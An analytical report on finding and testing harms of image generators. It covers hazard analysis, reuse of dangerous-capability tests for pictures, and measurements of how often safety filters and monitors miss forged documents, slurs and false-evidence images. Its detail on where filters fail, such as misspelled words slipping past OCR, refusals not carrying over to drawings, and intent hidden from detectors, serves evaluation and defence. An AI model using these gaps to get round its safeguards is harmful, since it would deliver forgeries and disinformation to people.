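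Expert red teaming starts from the product and the testers' imagination. It can turn up harms that nobody has listed, and in 2023 OpenAI's testers tried to forge official documents. It is harder to know how much red teaming adds, because OpenAI's 2025 addendum gives the share of attacks the system withstood but not how many new kinds of harm the testers discovered.

Structured hazard analysis comes from safety engineering, where companies use it for products such as cars and aircraft. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied two forms of it to image generators. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each step of a process and the ways it can go wrong, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The product of the three scores sets the failure's priority. In system-theoretic process analysis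 (STPA), the analyst starts from the people and software that control one another and asks what would happen if an instruction were missing, wrong or late.

The team applied both versions to three stages: preparing training data, combining the generator with its filters, and an artist's use of the finished product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated image generators. The team found 47 ways to fail using FMEA and 47 unsafe actions or omissions using STPA. Some of these overlap, and the team reports a total of more than 50 hazards and failures.

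Several entries describe how a coverage gap arises. In one, which received a priority score of 294 out of 1,000, nobody updates the prompt filter over time. In another, new filters are not ready when the product launches. The published tables do not mention forged documents. The team had assumed that the product's two filters looked only for "adult" content and that the user was a filmmaker preparing a storyboard. Rismani and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on how the analyst sets the scope. Their method works well for finding reasons a filter might not be ready in time, but someone must still identify the harm it should catch.

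A third method is to have a language model write the list. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a table with the people a system might affect as its rows and the system's possible errors as its columns. They turned each cell into an unfinished story, along the lines of "you are a job applicant, the system wrongly rejects you, and you may be harmed because...". They then had 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 finish the stories for five uses of AI, such as hiring and disease diagnosis. The workers and GPT-3 gave 4,113 answers, of which the researchers judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm.

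For each affected group, the crowd and GPT-3 found about equally many kinds of harm, and together they found 22% to 36% more than the better of the two alone. Part of this gain may come from having more answers, since each source finished every story three times and the combined list had six answers per story. A fairer test would have compared the combined list with six answers per story from one source.

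All nine professionals the team interviewed saw plausible harms that they thought they would have missed. But they had a great deal to read, and some suggested that the tool replaces the problem of thinking of harms with the problem of reviewing them. Reading the full set would take 69 hours at a minute per answer. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so these figures are weak evidence of the quality of a list a developer could generate today.

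The study dealt with classifiers' mistakes, not misuse of generators, but one detail suggests that the method would transfer. In early trials, some stories did not specify how people would use the system's output, and both the crowd and GPT-3 filled in problematic uses instead of consequences. Buçinca and colleagues reworded the stories to prevent this, but a developer looking for misuse could encourage it. The rows would be people who rely on documents, such as pharmacists, landlords and sellers, and the columns would be the documents a generator can now imitate.

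Other tools draw on past events. According to *RiskLens* (2026), BLIP collects undesirable effects of technology from online articles, while Farsight finds incident reports relevant to the application a developer is building and suggests possible harms. In the *Farsight* (2024) user study, people anticipated significantly more harms with the tool than with existing resources, and the quality of their ideas stayed about the same. Incident reports will contain little about an ability that no product had before, although reports of hand-made forgeries could fill some of that gap.

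Official lists of risks are also based on past evidence. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, defines twelve risks. The chemistry infographic fits its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the slur fits its entry on hateful content. None of the twelve short definitions mentions forged documents. The nearest is "information integrity", which concerns content that blurs fact and fiction or could feed large disinformation campaigns. A single false receipt sent to one employer fits this poorly. NIST limited the guide to risks with existing empirical evidence, so a developer can't rely on it to anticipate the effects of a new ability.

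Looking at past incidents is still useful, because new abilities often revive old harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined real incidents and found that earlier lists had already defined most of the harms involved. But filters may not stop a harm even when it has already been defined. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested moderation systems on publicly reported failures of language models and found a significant gap in protection.

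The methods cannot be ranked from these results, because one team counted kinds of harm per affected group, another counted ways for a process to fail, and OpenAI reported pass rates. Nobody ran all the methods on the same image generator to see which would list a fake receipt as a harm. On the present evidence, it is sensible to use the four questions and the grid for a first list, a language model to extend it, red teamers to test it, and a hazard analysis to make sure somebody is responsible for each missing filter.

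### What a generator adds to older tools

A sceptic could object that many of these harms are not new. People forged receipts in image editors long before image generators could produce legible text, so a model that does the same may not add enough harm to justify a new policy. OpenAI may have reasoned this way. It said its addendum covered the "marginal risks" it had focused on, and in 2023 it had judged other software more effective for forging official documents.

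The objection is right that a harm needs a baseline. NIST notes in a footnote that calling something harmful presumes a situation that it makes worse. Sometimes the difference is small, as in studies NIST cites in which the language models of the time gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine provided. But the harm surface also includes uses that a tool only makes easier. The question is therefore how much a generator changes the cost of forging, the skill it takes and the scale at which one person can do it.

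A simple model shows when each of these matters. Let *v* be what a forgery is worth to the forger if the recipient accepts it, *a* the chance of acceptance, *L* the forger's loss if the recipient rejects it, and *c* the cost of making it. Forging pays when

*a* × *v* > (1 − *a*) × *L* + *c*.

A generator lowers *c* for everyone and raises *a* for people whose handmade fakes would have been clumsy. The following figures are invented to show the effect.

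Cheaper forgery matters most for small frauds that people can repeat. Suppose a forger values an hour at $20 and needs 30 minutes to make a receipt in an image editor, but one minute with a generator. The cost per receipt falls from $10 to about 33 cents. If the approver accepts nearly every receipt and a rejected claim has no consequences, receipts for between about 33 cents and $10 become worth forging. The saving hardly matters for a single $500 claim, but making 200 different receipts takes a little over three hours instead of 100.

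A forged prescription is different because getting caught is expensive. Suppose the drug is worth $200 to the forger and a rejection costs $1,000 in legal trouble. If pharmacists accept a clumsy fake half the time, the expected gain is $100 and the expected loss is $500, so saving $10 of work doesn't make the forgery worthwhile. If a generator raises the acceptance rate to 90%, the expected gain rises to $180 and the expected loss falls to $100, so the forgery becomes profitable. The generator matters here because it replaces skill, so it adds little for a forger who was already good.

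Zhu and colleagues compared generated pictures with plain text made from the same requests. Raters thought the pictures supported all five harmful functions better, with the largest differences for evidence fabrication and interface simulation. This suggests that an image generator adds most to what a text chatbot can do in those two categories, which OpenAI's 2025 tables left out. The study did not compare generators with image editors, so it does not show how much a generator adds for someone who can already use an editor.

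The right baseline depends on the picture. The chemistry infographic should be compared with typed instructions that someone could find or request elsewhere. For the slur, the generator changes very little, because almost anyone can add a word to a photograph. The case for blocking it is mainly that a company may not want its own product to make slurs, and that users who did not ask for one should not receive one.

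If a developer leaves a harm off its list because older tools work just as well, it should record which tool it used for comparison and which version of the model it tested, so that someone can repeat the comparison when the model improves.

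## Deciding which danger tests to run again

A developer can use a list of harms to decide what to test, but an earlier product may already have passed some of the tests. Those earlier results matter most for danger tests, which measure whether a model without safeguards could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Some of these tests need outside experts or laboratory work, so a developer won't want to repeat them without a reason. When a model that used to answer in text starts drawing legible diagrams, the developer has to decide whether the old results still apply.

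### OpenAI's decisions at three image launches

In March 2025, OpenAI named weapons instructions as a risk of its new image generator, but said in a footnote that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond those it had originally run on GPT-4o. Preparedness evaluations are the danger tests OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for the most severe risks.

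OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the original tests. In the biology tests, experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat, with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. OpenAI rated the risk as low. Some red teamers worked with a version that could also produce images, but the biology tests covered only text.

One reasonable argument for relying on these results was that OpenAI had built the image generator into GPT-4o, and a model that doesn't know how to make a toxin can't draw correct instructions for making it. But this argument covers only what the model knows, and a diagram might explain that knowledge better than a paragraph. The red teamers of 2023 had also dismissed weapon diagrams partly because the pictures were inaccurate, and by 2025 it was no longer safe to assume they would be.

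OpenAI did run a new danger test for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. This was the test in which a bioweapons expert found possible novice uplift in a limited number of infographics. OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework requires before the release of a model with "High" capability in biology, although it did not announce that the model had reached that level.

The published evidence for uplift is thin. The expert judged the pictures, but OpenAI reported no trial in which novices used them. It also didn't publish how many pictures the expert saw, or whether ChatGPT's text answers would have helped as much. The framework defines High as meaningful help beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, and OpenAI reported no comparison with those tools.

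However, a precaution that takes little effort doesn't need strong evidence, and this one took fairly little. OpenAI had already decided to treat one of its text models as High in biology, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*, so it had a policy and a monitoring system to adapt. Its safety reasoning monitor applies the image version of that policy to both finished pictures and pictures that users upload for editing.

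OpenAI then tested the monitor on 772 images that it described as falling into the biological risk category. It reported that recall and precision (the share of flagged images that are harmful) were comparable to those of its text systems, but it gave no figures. If every image was harmful, the test could measure recall but not precision, because the monitor couldn't have flagged anything wrongly. The set presumably included some harmless biology pictures, or OpenAI measured precision another way. The set is large enough, since a monitor that catches 90% of 772 harmful images has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But outsiders can't tell how many dangerous pictures the monitor misses, because the same card gives recall for the whole safety stack but not for biology.

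In April, OpenAI treated cyberattacks differently, arguing that image models can't create and execute code in a way that would scale up attacks, so it had no evidence of a meaningful risk. It dismissed AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research, on the same grounds. The argument is strong for executing code but weaker for creating it, because a generator that renders text well can write a short program inside a picture, and OCR can turn the picture back into code for a person to run. A developer can test whether the program would be any good.

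In September 2026, OpenAI tested the two models behind Images 2.5 on biology and cyber questions originally written for language models. It told each model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, then graded only the answer, using the existing criteria. Neither model reached the High threshold in either domain, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards anyway. It still ruled out self-improvement by argument rather than by testing.

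For the newer models, the test supported what OpenAI had argued about cyber risk in April. Its text models had meanwhile become much more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats three of them as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published five days before the Images 2.5 card, rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, one level above High. These are different models from the image generators, so the gap in ratings doesn't isolate the effect of the output form. Still, in this case an image generator did not deserve the same rating as the company's best text model.

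The September results don't overturn the expert's judgement in April, because the expert looked at complete pictures and the September graders looked only at the final answer. OpenAI also says that Images 2.5 improves the accuracy and layout of infographics, which is directly relevant to what the expert was judging, but it reports no second expert review. OpenAI was therefore right to keep the safeguards.

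### Why text and image results can differ

A picture can be more dangerous than a text answer from the same company's model. Diagrams can clearly show how parts fit together, which a reader of plain text has to work out. If the system searched the web before drawing, the picture may also contain knowledge that the image model lacks. A model that has learned to refuse a request in text may not refuse to draw the answer.

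One reason a picture can also be less dangerous is that it may contain rendering errors. If a generator writes each quantity correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 quantities in a procedure right in only 36% of pictures. An expert may notice and correct a wrong quantity, but a novice probably won't, so rendering errors reduce uplift more for novices than for experts.

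A picture also leaves little room for reasoning, because it holds far less text than a long answer. Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out their working. OpenAI's instruction to draw the working as well as the answer partly addresses this problem.

Tools matter too, especially for hacking. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o could use hacking software for up to 30 rounds per attempt, reading the result of each command before trying the next. A model that returns one finished picture can't do that. OpenAI didn't name the cyber tests it adapted in September. If they were single questions, they measured what the model knew about hacking but not whether it could carry out an attack, which is the hardest part to do through pictures.

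A low score on a converted test is therefore hard to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge to answer, it may not have had room to work out the answer, or it may have had the right answer and misspelled it. The cause matters for planning because the next version may well spell correctly.

A developer can separate these causes by testing the complete system in three ways. The system answers the questions in text, answers them inside a picture, and copies correct answers it has been given into a picture. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gets 80% right in text and 45% in pictures, and copies 60% of the supplied answers correctly. If copying errors are independent of knowledge, they would reduce the text score from 80% to 48%. That would explain nearly all of the drop to 45%, so the developer should expect the picture score to approach 80% once rendering improves. If the system had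 copied 98% correctly, the main cause would be something else, perhaps the lack of room to work out the answers.

### An earlier case: tests converted to speech

OpenAI had already reused a large stock of text tests in 2024, when it added voice to GPT-4o. It converted the questions to speech with its own text-to-speech software, played them to the model and, in most cases, scored only the words of the reply.

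On a set of safety tests, the model scored 0.99 in text and 1.0 in speech for avoiding unsafe output, and 0.89 in text and 0.91 in speech for not refusing permitted requests. Its training to refuse had carried over to speech. This is encouraging for images, but it is one result, and speech is closer to text than drawing is because both consist of words.

OpenAI listed three limits of the method, and each has a counterpart in images.

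- Text-to-speech software handles some material badly, including equations and code. OpenAI left such questions out or reworded them, and it warned that a mistake could come from the software instead of the model. When a model has to answer in a picture, small or garbled lettering causes the same uncertainty.
- Synthetic questions may not resemble what users say. They lack background noise, people talking over one another and much of the variety in tone. OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. Similarly, people who want dangerous pictures are unlikely to phrase their requests as exam questions.
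- A transcript leaves out everything about the sound except the words. For a picture, a graded answer leaves out the drawing and the layout.

The last limit mattered during testing, when the model occasionally began to imitate the user's voice, which could help someone impersonate another person. A transcript of such a reply can look normal. OpenAI found the problem because people were listening, and it built a separate classifier to stop the output when the voice is not an approved one. A test that checks only the words could similarly miss the danger of a forged certificate, which may be convincing because of its seal and letterhead.

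OpenAI tested persuasion in both speech and text, and rated the voice as low risk and text as barely medium. In its voice study of more than 3,800 people in the United States, AI audio clips changed political opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with the AI changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person. The voice and text studies measured different opinions, so their results aren't directly comparable. But red teamers had worried that false claims would be more persuasive when spoken, and a developer who relied on that worry alone would have overestimated the risk from the voice.

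The rest of the Preparedness tests covered only text in 2024. Seven months before the image launch, OpenAI had a working method for converting tests and had used it on refusal tests, but not on biology or hacking tests.

### What current rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out three weeks after the March image launch and replaced the edition OpenAI cited in its footnote. It applies to any new or updated product with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a report on its safeguards. An existing model can come back into scope if significant new features mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. If a model stayed below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or compressing it ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have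 grown significantly. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

The newer rules would not clearly have required a test. Legible text in pictures could count as a significant new feature, but "plausible chance" leaves the decision to the company's judgement. In March 2025 the committee could have answered no in good faith, because GPT-4o had rated low in biology.

OpenAI is now revising the framework, a plan reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August 2026, there were early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security during development, but not new output forms. OpenAI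 still applied the 2025 thresholds when it assessed Astra, as its *Path to Astra* explains.

Laws add further triggers for reassessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to reassess the risks and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting them has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes what a model can do, new uses or connections that raise the risk, and a serious incident. A new form of output isn't listed, but it could fall under either of the first two.

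OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model. Whether these rules cover a model depends partly on legal thresholds for the computing power used to train it, so an image generator trained with less could be exempt even if its pictures were dangerous.

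Company frameworks that use computing power to trigger tests have a similar weakness. In 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective computing power or every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the figures are examples of this kind of trigger, not current rules. Because such triggers depend on the amount of training, they could miss a small update that lets a model answer in pictures.

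None of OpenAI's triggers would make it retest whether its image generator can forge documents. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Fake receipts for $50 each would cause $1 billion in losses only after 20 million successful claims, which would not count as a single incident. A developer that wants to recheck whether its generator can forge a birth certificate needs a separate trigger for that test.

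### When to retest

Under the legal framework, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they may stop holding. A developer can likewise record why a model passed each danger test, and repeat the test when a new form of output could make that reason no longer true.

| Why the model passed | What a new output form may change | What to run |
|---|---|---|
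| It lacked the knowledge | Often little, unless the product adds web search or a stronger model | A sample of the old questions, answered in the new form |
| Its output was too inaccurate to use | The whole basis for the result | The full test, with experts judging complete outputs |
| It refused | Refusals may not carry over | The old harmful requests, in the new form |
| It could not act, for example by running code | Nothing, unless the product also gains tools | A written argument, checked with a small sample |

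In March 2025, this rule would have led to a different decision from OpenAI's. GPT-4o's low risk rating in biology was based on the help its text gave, so testing a sample of questions answered in pictures would have been enough. Retesting weapon diagrams would have required an expert, because the reassuring 2023 result was based partly on the pictures being inaccurate. Retesting official documents would also have required an expert, in this case someone who checks documents for a living. Nobody knows what these tests would have found.

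The one exception to the rule is that a company that already applies strong safeguards to its text models can extend them to the new output form without waiting for a capability test, as OpenAI in effect did for Images 2.5. It should then put most of its effort into testing whether the monitor recognises dangerous content in that form. A capability test still helps the company decide whether the safeguards are worth the harmless requests they block.

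Generating the pictures is cheap. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 Flare* lists a price of $30 per million tokens of image output. Assuming a dense page takes 5,000 tokens, each page would cost 15 cents, and a thousand questions with ten attempts each would cost $1,500. Expert review costs more. An expert who spends ten minutes on each of 300 pictures needs 50 hours, and few people are qualified to judge instructions for making toxins. A launch may also have to wait for the result.

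The main argument against retesting everything is that experts who spend time on unlikely risks have less time for models such as Astra, where the danger is well established. Testing three kinds of severe risk in two output forms and five languages takes 30 rounds for each release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent updates, most of them for new or revised models.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A company that responds to each alarm with a new filter will end up blocking diagrams that biology students and teachers have good reason to want.

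These objections apply mainly to expert reviews and much less to a small automated sample. A developer can run such a sample for every new output form, as long as it doesn't read too much into a good result. If none of 100 pictures gives dangerous help, the true rate could still be about 3%. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. The developer should therefore set the level that triggers an expert review well below the danger threshold.

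If the harm could lie in the drawing or the layout, a good score on the sample shouldn't rule out an expert review, because a sample that grades only final answers can't detect that harm. Images 2.5's makers advertised better infographics, so by this rule they should have asked a bioweapons expert to review its infographics again.

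## Measuring what the existing filters miss

Tests for dangerous capabilities leave out an image generator's safeguards, so a developer also has to test the filters to learn what they miss. Outside researchers tested filters with text-heavy images and found that most of the harmful ones got through. OpenAI reports a safe outcome for more than 99% of the hostile requests in its own test. Both results can be right because the researchers and OpenAI counted different things.

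### The test procedure

A filter test measures recall, the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. A developer can run the test in five steps.

1. **Build harmful examples from the harm list.** For each harm, the developer writes requests, generates pictures with the model it is about to release, and has people confirm that each picture is harmful. Without this check, the set will include failed attempts that a good filter should let through.

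2. **Add harmless controls of the same form.** If the harmful examples are forged certificates and the controls are landscapes, a filter that blocks every document gets a perfect score. Better controls would be school prizes, blank templates and certificates marked "specimen".

3. **Run each layer alone on every example.** In normal use, a picture that the prompt filter prevents never reaches the output filter. For the test, the developer lets every request through and records what each layer would have done. Keeping these records picture by picture shows whether the layers miss the same ones.

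4. **Run all the layers together.** This includes the chat model, whose refusals the developer should count separately from blocked pictures.

5. **Report recall and the false positive rate for each harm, with the number of examples.** An average over all harms can hide one that the filters never catch.

Suppose a filter flags 150 of 200 forged certificates and 20 of 400 controls. Its recall is 75% and its false positive rate is 5%. If one certificate in 1,000 is a forgery, then out of 100,000 certificates the filter catches 75 of the 100 forgeries but also flags 4,995 harmless ones, so more than 98% of its alarms are false.

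A fake receipt made for expenses fraud can be identical to one made as a film prop. An output filter that receives only the picture will flag both equally often, so its recall on the fraudulent receipts equals its false positive rate on the props, however good the filter is. The developer therefore has to use test examples that include both the picture and the conversation that produced it.

### How much separate filters catch

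Kumar and colleagues measured how well filters catch slurs, insults and sexual words in pictures. They gave five openly available generators requests from their test set, ToxicBench, which contains requests known to make generators write such words. They then tried three filters on the pictures. Two of them, the standard Stable Diffusion filter and the Multiheaded Detector, are meant to catch nude or violent scenes. The team built the third by combining OCR, which extracts the words from the picture, with Detoxify, a classifier that scores them for offensiveness. The table gives the share of pictures each filter flagged.

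| Generator | Multiheaded Detector | Stable Diffusion filter | OCR plus text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| SD3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

Detoxify flagged all of the offensive words as typed in the requests. The misses in the last column therefore occurred because the generator misspelled the word or OCR misread it. In some SD3 pictures, people could still recognise the offensive word, but Detoxify gave the extracted text a toxicity score below 0.1. FLUX produced the most legible text of the five generators, and the OCR method worked best on its pictures. Better text rendering makes it possible to generate pictures with offensive words, but it also makes those words easier to detect.

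The figures for the weaker generators may overstate what the filter misses. They count every picture that was supposed to contain an offensive word, but some of SDXL's probably contained no readable text, and the filter would have been right to pass those. The test was also easy in one respect, because Detoxify already recognised every word in it. Kumar and colleagues give "yellow fever" as an example of a phrase that no text classifier they tried would flag. On a hospital sign it names a disease, but next to people of certain ethnic groups it can suggest a sexual preference. OCR extracts only the words, so it discards the context needed to distinguish the two meanings.

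This method would do little about a forged certificate, which contains no offensive words. Zhu and colleagues tested detectors on harms of that sort. They randomly sampled 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and made 200 harmless pictures as controls in the same forms, such as guides, interfaces, documents and notices. They then ran five dedicated detectors, models that other teams had trained to recognise unsafe pictures.

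| Detector | What it received | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture and request | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at practically the same rate, so its flags did not indicate harm. Zhu and colleagues had given it a written policy covering all ten risk domains in the test set, including financial fraud and forged credentials, so a missing policy can't explain the failure. Shieldstral, a smaller model, caught eight times as many harmful pictures with the same policy. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% with that policy, and a redesigned check from the same paper did better. A written policy is therefore necessary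 but may achieve very little if the detector can't apply it.

Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many pictures when it also received the request. This probably overstates the benefit in real use, because human reviewers accepted a request into the test set only if it had a clear harmful objective, and someone planning fraud has no reason to reveal theirs.

The zeros in the last column are also less reassuring than they look. A filter that flags none of 200 controls could still have a true false positive rate of about 1.5%. OpenAI's users make 4 billion pictures a week, so a filter with that rate could block up to 60 million harmless ones. The controls were also fairly easy. They showed everyday, educational and administrative scenes in the right forms, but none was designed as a near miss, such as a prop certificate for a film about fraud. GPT Image 2 made all the controls, while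 the harmful pictures presumably came from all 11 generators in the study. This difference matters little when testing existing detectors, but a developer who trained a new filter on these two sets might end up with one that detects GPT Image 2's style rather than harmful content.

### How often generators deliver the harmful picture

Researchers outside a company usually can't run its safety layers one at a time, but they can send harmful requests to the finished product and look at what comes back.

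Zhu and colleagues sent their 669 requests to 11 generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. The resulting pictures averaged 4.46 on the judges' 1-to-5 scale for realised harm. GPT Image 2 refused the most requests, but if technical failures were rare, about 90% of its 669 requests still produced a picture that scored above 4. With so few refusals, differences in harm between generators came mostly from how well they could draw, which fits the 0.96 rank correlation between generation quality and realised harm.

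AI models gave these scores, so the team checked them by having three people rate each of 300 pictures. The rank correlations between human and automated scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94. The researchers chose pictures that covered the full range of scores, which tends to make agreement look stronger than it would on a random sample. Still, the typical difference between the two was only 0.20 to 0.35 points.

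The judges also rated how usable each picture was for its harmful purpose. Of the five functions, evidence fabrication had the lowest average, 3.57, and persuasive packaging had the highest, 4.09. Many of the fabricated records in the set may contradict themselves, as the water certificate does, which would make them less useful as evidence. A real forger would avoid such contradictions, so the low average does not mean that generators are bad at forgery.

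*False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower harm, pictures that look like evidence for a false claim. Its test set, EpiReal-Bench, starts from 1,000 claims that human reviewers confirmed to be false, all about real people, organisations, places or events. The team put each claim into ten formats, including a newspaper page, an official document, a phone alert and a chat record. An AI judge scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how convincingly it presented the claim as true, and only a 5 counted as a success.

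The team also asked the generators whether the claims were true. Nano Banana 2 answered in text. The others had to answer with a picture, which another AI model then interpreted.

| Generator | False claims it recognised as false | Direct requests that fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 100% | 77.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% |

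GPT Image 2 identified every false claim as false but still turned most of them into convincing evidence. It also accepted 98.2% of a separate set of true claims, so it wasn't simply labelling everything false. The model could tell that the claims were false, but nothing in the process used that ability to refuse the request. Grok and Seedream have the same problem, and they also failed to identify many of the claims as false, so a filter that relied on those models' own answers would miss these claims.

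The format made a large difference. GPT Image 2 fully succeeded with 93.9% of social media posts and 92.3% of newspaper pages, but with only 23.9% of documentary photographs. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rate for photographs to stronger safeguards. Another possible reason is that a newspaper page can state the claim in a headline, while a photograph has to convey it almost without words, so a photograph could score below 5 even if no safeguard intervened. If so, text rendering accounts for much of the difference between the formats.

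The comparison between formats is less precise for Nano Banana 2. Its published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 80 pictures per format, so each has a margin of error of around ten percentage points.

### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI tested the safety layers of Images 2.0 separately. It wrote 3,112 requests intended to produce forbidden pictures and let the generator answer them. A grading model judged ten times whether each picture broke OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI used the consensus. The company then checked which of the violating pictures each layer would have caught. It did the same for thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can use tools before it draws. That mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the requests more than once to collect enough.

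| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the output filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one of them | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes, out of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

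The 99.1% includes the 2,427 pictures that broke no rule to begin with. It depends on how often the generator produces a violating picture as well as on how many of those the filters catch:

unsafe outcomes = share of pictures that violate × share of violations missed.

In instant mode, the model generates violating pictures 22.0% of the time and the filters miss 3.9% of them, so violating pictures get through about 0.9% of the time. In thinking mode, the figures are 6.7% and 12.5%, which gives about 0.8%. The overall rates are similar, but the filters miss about three times as large a share of violating pictures in thinking mode. The thinking model makes up for this because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. If it failed to detect a new harm, it wouldn't make that adjustment, and users would be relying on the weaker filtering.

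The card does not report how often the stack blocks permitted requests, though OpenAI did publish such figures in 2025. Without this rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the filtering that achieves 96.1% recall hinders ordinary users.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI broke the results down by policy category. It tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, and reported how many requests ended in a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that reached the user. The last two columns below, which are not in the card, show blocked requests as a share of blocked and unsafe requests combined. This share equals the filters' recall if every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture.

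| Category | Unsafe pictures shown, Sunburst | Unsafe pictures shown, Flare | Implied recall, Sunburst | Implied recall, Flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 99% | 99% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 97% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 96% | 86% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 95% | 95% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 96% | 92% |
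| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 94% | 89% |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 78% | 74% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 94% | 93% |

Wrongdoing has the highest miss rate for both new models, and its implied recall is the lowest by a wide margin. Without the filters, about 90% of the sexual requests would have given Sunburst's users an unsafe picture, compared with 13% of the wrongdoing requests. With the filters, more unsafe wrongdoing pictures than sexual ones reached users. Sexual content is usually clear from a picture's subject, while wrongdoing often depends on the picture's purpose, which is harder to detect.

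The evidence for this ranking is thin, though. The wrongdoing percentages are consistent with a set of 245 requests in which Sunburst showed seven unsafe pictures, Flare eight, and Images 2.0 six. Images 2.0 had slightly higher miss rates for extremism and abuse than for wrongdoing. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old and new models in unsafe pictures shown. It has since released Images 2.6, so these results describe models that are one version old.

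### Why the results differ

OpenAI offers the same image generator in ChatGPT as Images 2.0 and to outside developers as GPT Image 2. In OpenAI's test, the filters caught 96.1% of the violating pictures, but in the test by Zhu and colleagues, safeguards stopped 5.4% of the harmful requests. Three differences between the tests can explain most of the gap between these results.

The three studies define a violation differently. OpenAI's grader applies OpenAI's policy. The judges in the other two studies looked at whether a picture carried out the harmful function in the request, or made a false claim look true, regardless of the company's rules. If a model generated a newspaper page for a novelist about an invented event involving a real city, EpiReal-Bench would count it as a failure, although a developer may want to allow it.

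The rate of safe outcomes depends heavily on what the policy forbids, even when the images and filters stay the same. Suppose OpenAI added 1,000 requests for fake receipts to its 3,112, and every receipt reached the user. If its policy doesn't forbid them, the grader counts all 1,000 as safe, and the rate rises from 99.1% to 99.3%. If the policy does forbid them, the rate falls to 75.0%.

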